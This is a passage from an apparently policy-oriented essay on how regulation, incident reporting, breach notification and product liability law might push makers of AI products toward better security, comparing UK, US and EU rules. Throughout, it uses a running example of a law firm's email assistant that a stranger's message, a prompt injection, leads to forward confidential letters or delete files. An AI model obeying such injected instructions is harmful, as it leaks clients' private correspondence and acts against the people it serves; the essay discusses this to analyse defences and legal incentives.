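DSIT published its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* (2025) on 31 January 2025. ETSI based a technical specification on it, then the European standard EN 304 223, which it released that December. According to ETSI's *A world first* (2026), the standard has 13 principles covering five stages of an AI system's life, from design to end of life. The principles include testing the system, keeping records of its data and prompts, telling users about changes, and monitoring how it behaves. An accompanying guide works through examples, including a law firm that combines a language model with confidential case files.

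One provision of the code tells developers to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, which comes close to addressing the email assistant's problem. But the assistant's maker could claim to comply already, because an assistant that answers email needs permission to send it. The NCSC's later advice is stricter because it would withdraw that permission whenever the prompt contains a stranger's message.

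There is little evidence on how many suppliers follow the code. DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security services and found that 92 percent knew of the code and half referred to it when creating or selling their services. One would expect high awareness among companies that sell security. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covered businesses in general. In late 2025, 31 percent were using AI, adopting it or considering it, and only 24 percent of those had any practices for managing its cyber risks. Neither survey measured how many makers of AI products follow the code. An easy way to start would be to check suppliers' websites for disclosure policies, as Copper Horse does for devices.

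The government decided on a law 15 months after the final device code. Ministers have announced no plan to make the AI code mandatory in the 22 months since it was published. They plan to update it to match the European standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

Copying the device law would not be enough either. Anyone can check from outside whether a supplier meets that law's three duties, but many of the AI code's principles concern work inside the company, such as assessing threats.

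### Telling the authorities

UK ministers have turned to incident reporting instead. On 12 October, the government announced that it would consider how organisations should report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). A week later, ministers tabled an amendment on AI cyber incidents, with regulations to follow after consultation with industry, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

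The bill aims to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities, so the law firm would probably fall outside it. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks, who said the duty's effect will depend on which organisations it covers and how it defines an incident. She also wanted organisations to monitor their agents as they run, because companies have often reported incidents months after they happened. Her company sells security products, but she is right that organisations cannot report attacks they have not noticed, and prompt injections are easy to miss.

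Even if reports to the authorities lead to better rules, they put less pressure on the supplier when customers never hear about them.

### Telling the victims

Since July 2003, California's breach notification law has required companies to tell residents when an unauthorised person obtains certain unencrypted personal data about them, such as a name with a social security number. The law set no security standard, but legislators expected companies to take more care to avoid the embarrassment of disclosing a breach. They also expected residents to protect themselves once notified.

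In the best-known early case, California law required the data broker ChoicePoint to tell about 35,000 residents in 2005 that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had opened accounts and bought their records. After protests, it also notified more than 100,000 people in other states, where it had no such duty. It later paid $15 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission. Many other states soon adopted laws similar to California's.

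States adopted breach disclosure laws at different times, which made it possible to compare them. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), by Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, uses identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. It compares the change in complaints after a state adopted a law with the change over the same period in states that had not yet done so. Suppose two states each have 80 complaints per 100,000 people, and one adopts a law. If complaints rise to 94 in that state and 100 in the other, the law appears to have prevented 6 complaints per 100,000 people. The comparison removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of trends that affect the whole country.

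"Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?" estimated that state laws requiring companies to notify people of breaches reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 percent on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. The true effect could be larger than 6.1 percent, because people who get a warning letter may be more likely to notice and report a theft, which would hide some of the reduction. It could be smaller if states that adopted the laws early were also taking other measures against identity theft.

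The estimate also doesn't show whether companies improved their security. Identity theft would fall even if companies stayed as careless as before, provided that people notified of a breach asked their banks to watch for fraud. This matters a good deal for AI suppliers, because a client whose letters have been leaked and read can do much less to protect herself than someone whose bank can replace a stolen card number.

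California's law would miss many leaks from the email assistant, because information such as merger plans is not the kind of personal data it lists. If the leaked letters contained listed data, the law firm would have to tell the people concerned, and a product maker that stored the firm's mail would have to tell the firm. The law exempts encrypted data, which gave companies a practical reason to encrypt their files. Encryption would not help here, because the assistant can summarise a message only after other software has decrypted it.

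The GDPR covers more kinds of personal data. An organisation must normally report a breach to its national authority within 72 hours of learning of it, and must tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Having to write to its own clients might lead the law firm to demand a safer assistant or change supplier. But a duty that begins only when the firm learns of a breach gives it a reason not to look closely for breaches. Legislators could weaken that incentive by requiring the product maker to keep logs of what the assistant read and sent.

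### Why Microsoft changed course

Suppliers have sometimes improved security under pressure from customers, without a specific legal duty to do so. Microsoft is the largest example. In July 2001 a worm called Code Red spread through the company's web server software, and another, Nimda, followed in September. Within days of Nimda, the research firm Gartner advised companies hit by both worms to look at competing products, one of which, Apache, was free.

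On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that security should come before new features. Microsoft then stopped most development of Windows for about two months while it trained thousands of programmers and had them search existing code for flaws. It later made secure development practices compulsory for its main products, in the programme that Lipner led.

Microsoft had little to fear from lawsuits. The licence for Windows XP, released in October 2001, limited a customer's damages to the price of the software or five dollars, whichever was greater. Microsoft did face some legal pressure over Passport, its sign-in service. Privacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission about Passport in 2001, and in August 2002 the company settled charges that it had exaggerated the service's security. That case concerned what Microsoft had told customers, and the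 settlement came months after Gates's message.

The change was slow to reach users. The Slammer and Blaster worms caused widespread damage in 2003. In August 2004, three years after Code Red, Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on an improved firewall by default. Britain took more than twice as long to bring in a law after Mirai.

Market pressure worked on Microsoft because the damage was obvious, everyone knew whose software was at fault, and customers could switch to competitors. In the law firm's case, a prompt injection can pass unnoticed, the fault may lie in the assistant or in the model, and competing assistants share the weakness. If a prompt injection spread from mailbox to mailbox by itself, as NIST's catalogue describes, it would look much more like Code Red, and customers might well react as they did in 2001. But relying on that reaction would mean that security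 improved only after some people's letters had leaked.

### How software makers avoid liability

Liability is supposed to make suppliers act sooner by making them pay for harm they could have prevented. Software makers have largely avoided it through their contracts. A typical licence supplies the program "as is", without a promise that it works, and limits any damages to what the customer paid.

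Mortenson, a construction company, used a program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. In 2000, the supreme court of Washington State enforced the program's licence, which limited damages to the price of the program. Courts do not always enforce such limits. In England, a computer company's software overstated the population of St Albans, which cost the city's council more than £1 million in local taxes and government contributions. The court refused to enforce a £100,000 cap on liability because it considered the cap unreasonable, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 1996.

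The law firm has probably accepted a licence of this kind. Its client has not, so the licence does not bind her. But she faces the obstacles that Musser and colleagues listed, especially the limits on recovering purely financial losses. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed a law that would stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability, while protecting companies that followed secure practices. Congress had not passed such a law when the administration left office in January 2025.

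If a negligence claim did get to court, the judge would have to decide which precautions were worth taking. One approach, which American judges have used since the *Carroll Towing* case of 1947, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it is expected to prevent. Suppose 10,000 law firms use the assistant, and each faces a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a leak that costs its clients £1 million. The expected harm is £1 million a year. If software that blocks outgoing mail costs the maker £200,000 a year, leaving it out looks careless.

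But the restriction also takes something from customers. If automatic replies are worth £150 a year to each firm, losing them adds £1.5 million to the cost of the precaution. The total is then £1.7 million, more than the harm it prevents, so the maker would win. The result changes if the client's lawyer shows that the maker could have had one model read the mail and ordinary software send standard replies. In the earlier example, that design kept 52 of the 60 minutes saved each day. The lost value would fall to £200,000 and the full cost to £400,000, so the maker would lose.

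The result therefore depends on whether the court hears about the better design. Under strict liability, the maker pays for the harm even if it was not careless, so it has to look for the cheapest safe design itself. Unless the law also makes it buy insurance, a start-up with £50,000 in the bank might still take the risk, since it could not pay a £1 million claim anyway.

### The EU's new liability rules

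The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive goes some way towards strict liability for software. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

Under the new directive, all software is a product, including AI systems and software that customers use through a website. The exception is free and open-source software supplied outside a business. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the maker was careless. A court judging whether a product was defective must consider the cybersecurity requirements that bear on its safety. The maker can be liable for failing to supply a security update. It remains liable even if a hacker contributed to the harm, and it cannot exclude its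 liability by contract.

The directive also makes defects in complicated systems easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence once the victim has made a plausible case, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim win, once the Act's main duties apply.

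The directive limits the harms for which the law firm's client could claim. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used for professional purposes.

| What a stranger makes the assistant do | Possible claim under the directive |
|---|---|
| Forward a client's confidential letters | No, unless the leak causes a medically recognised psychological injury |
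| Delete a law firm's case files | No, because the firm used the data professionally |
| Delete a private user's family photographs | Yes, for the resulting financial loss |
| Send a patient the wrong dose of a medicine, which makes the patient ill | Yes |

According to the preamble, a privacy breach or a purely financial loss does not by itself lead to liability under the directive. The directive therefore largely excludes the theft of correspondence, the most obvious danger of an email assistant. Someone whose CV the ranking program unfairly rejected could not claim under it either. Where the directive does apply, it reaches further up the supply chain than a contract would, because the developer of a defective component can be liable alongside the product maker. A court would still have to decide whether a language model is defective because of a weakness that every current model has.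 In most member states, a maker can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that would be hard to argue about prompt injection after 2022.

In 2022 the Commission proposed separate rules that would have made it easier to sue over harm caused by AI when someone was at fault, including kinds of harm that the directive does not cover. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

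The client's best claim in Europe may be under the GDPR, which entitles people to compensation for harm, including distress, caused by a breach of its rules. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency that had exposed the data of millions of people. It held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate, but that the organisation holding the data must show that its measures were appropriate. It also held that a person's well-founded fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as harm. If the client's letters contained her personal data, the law firm would have to explain to a court why its assistant was able to send email while reading a message from a stranger. If the firm lost, it could try to recover the money from the product's maker, but the licence probably limits such a claim to the price of the subscription.
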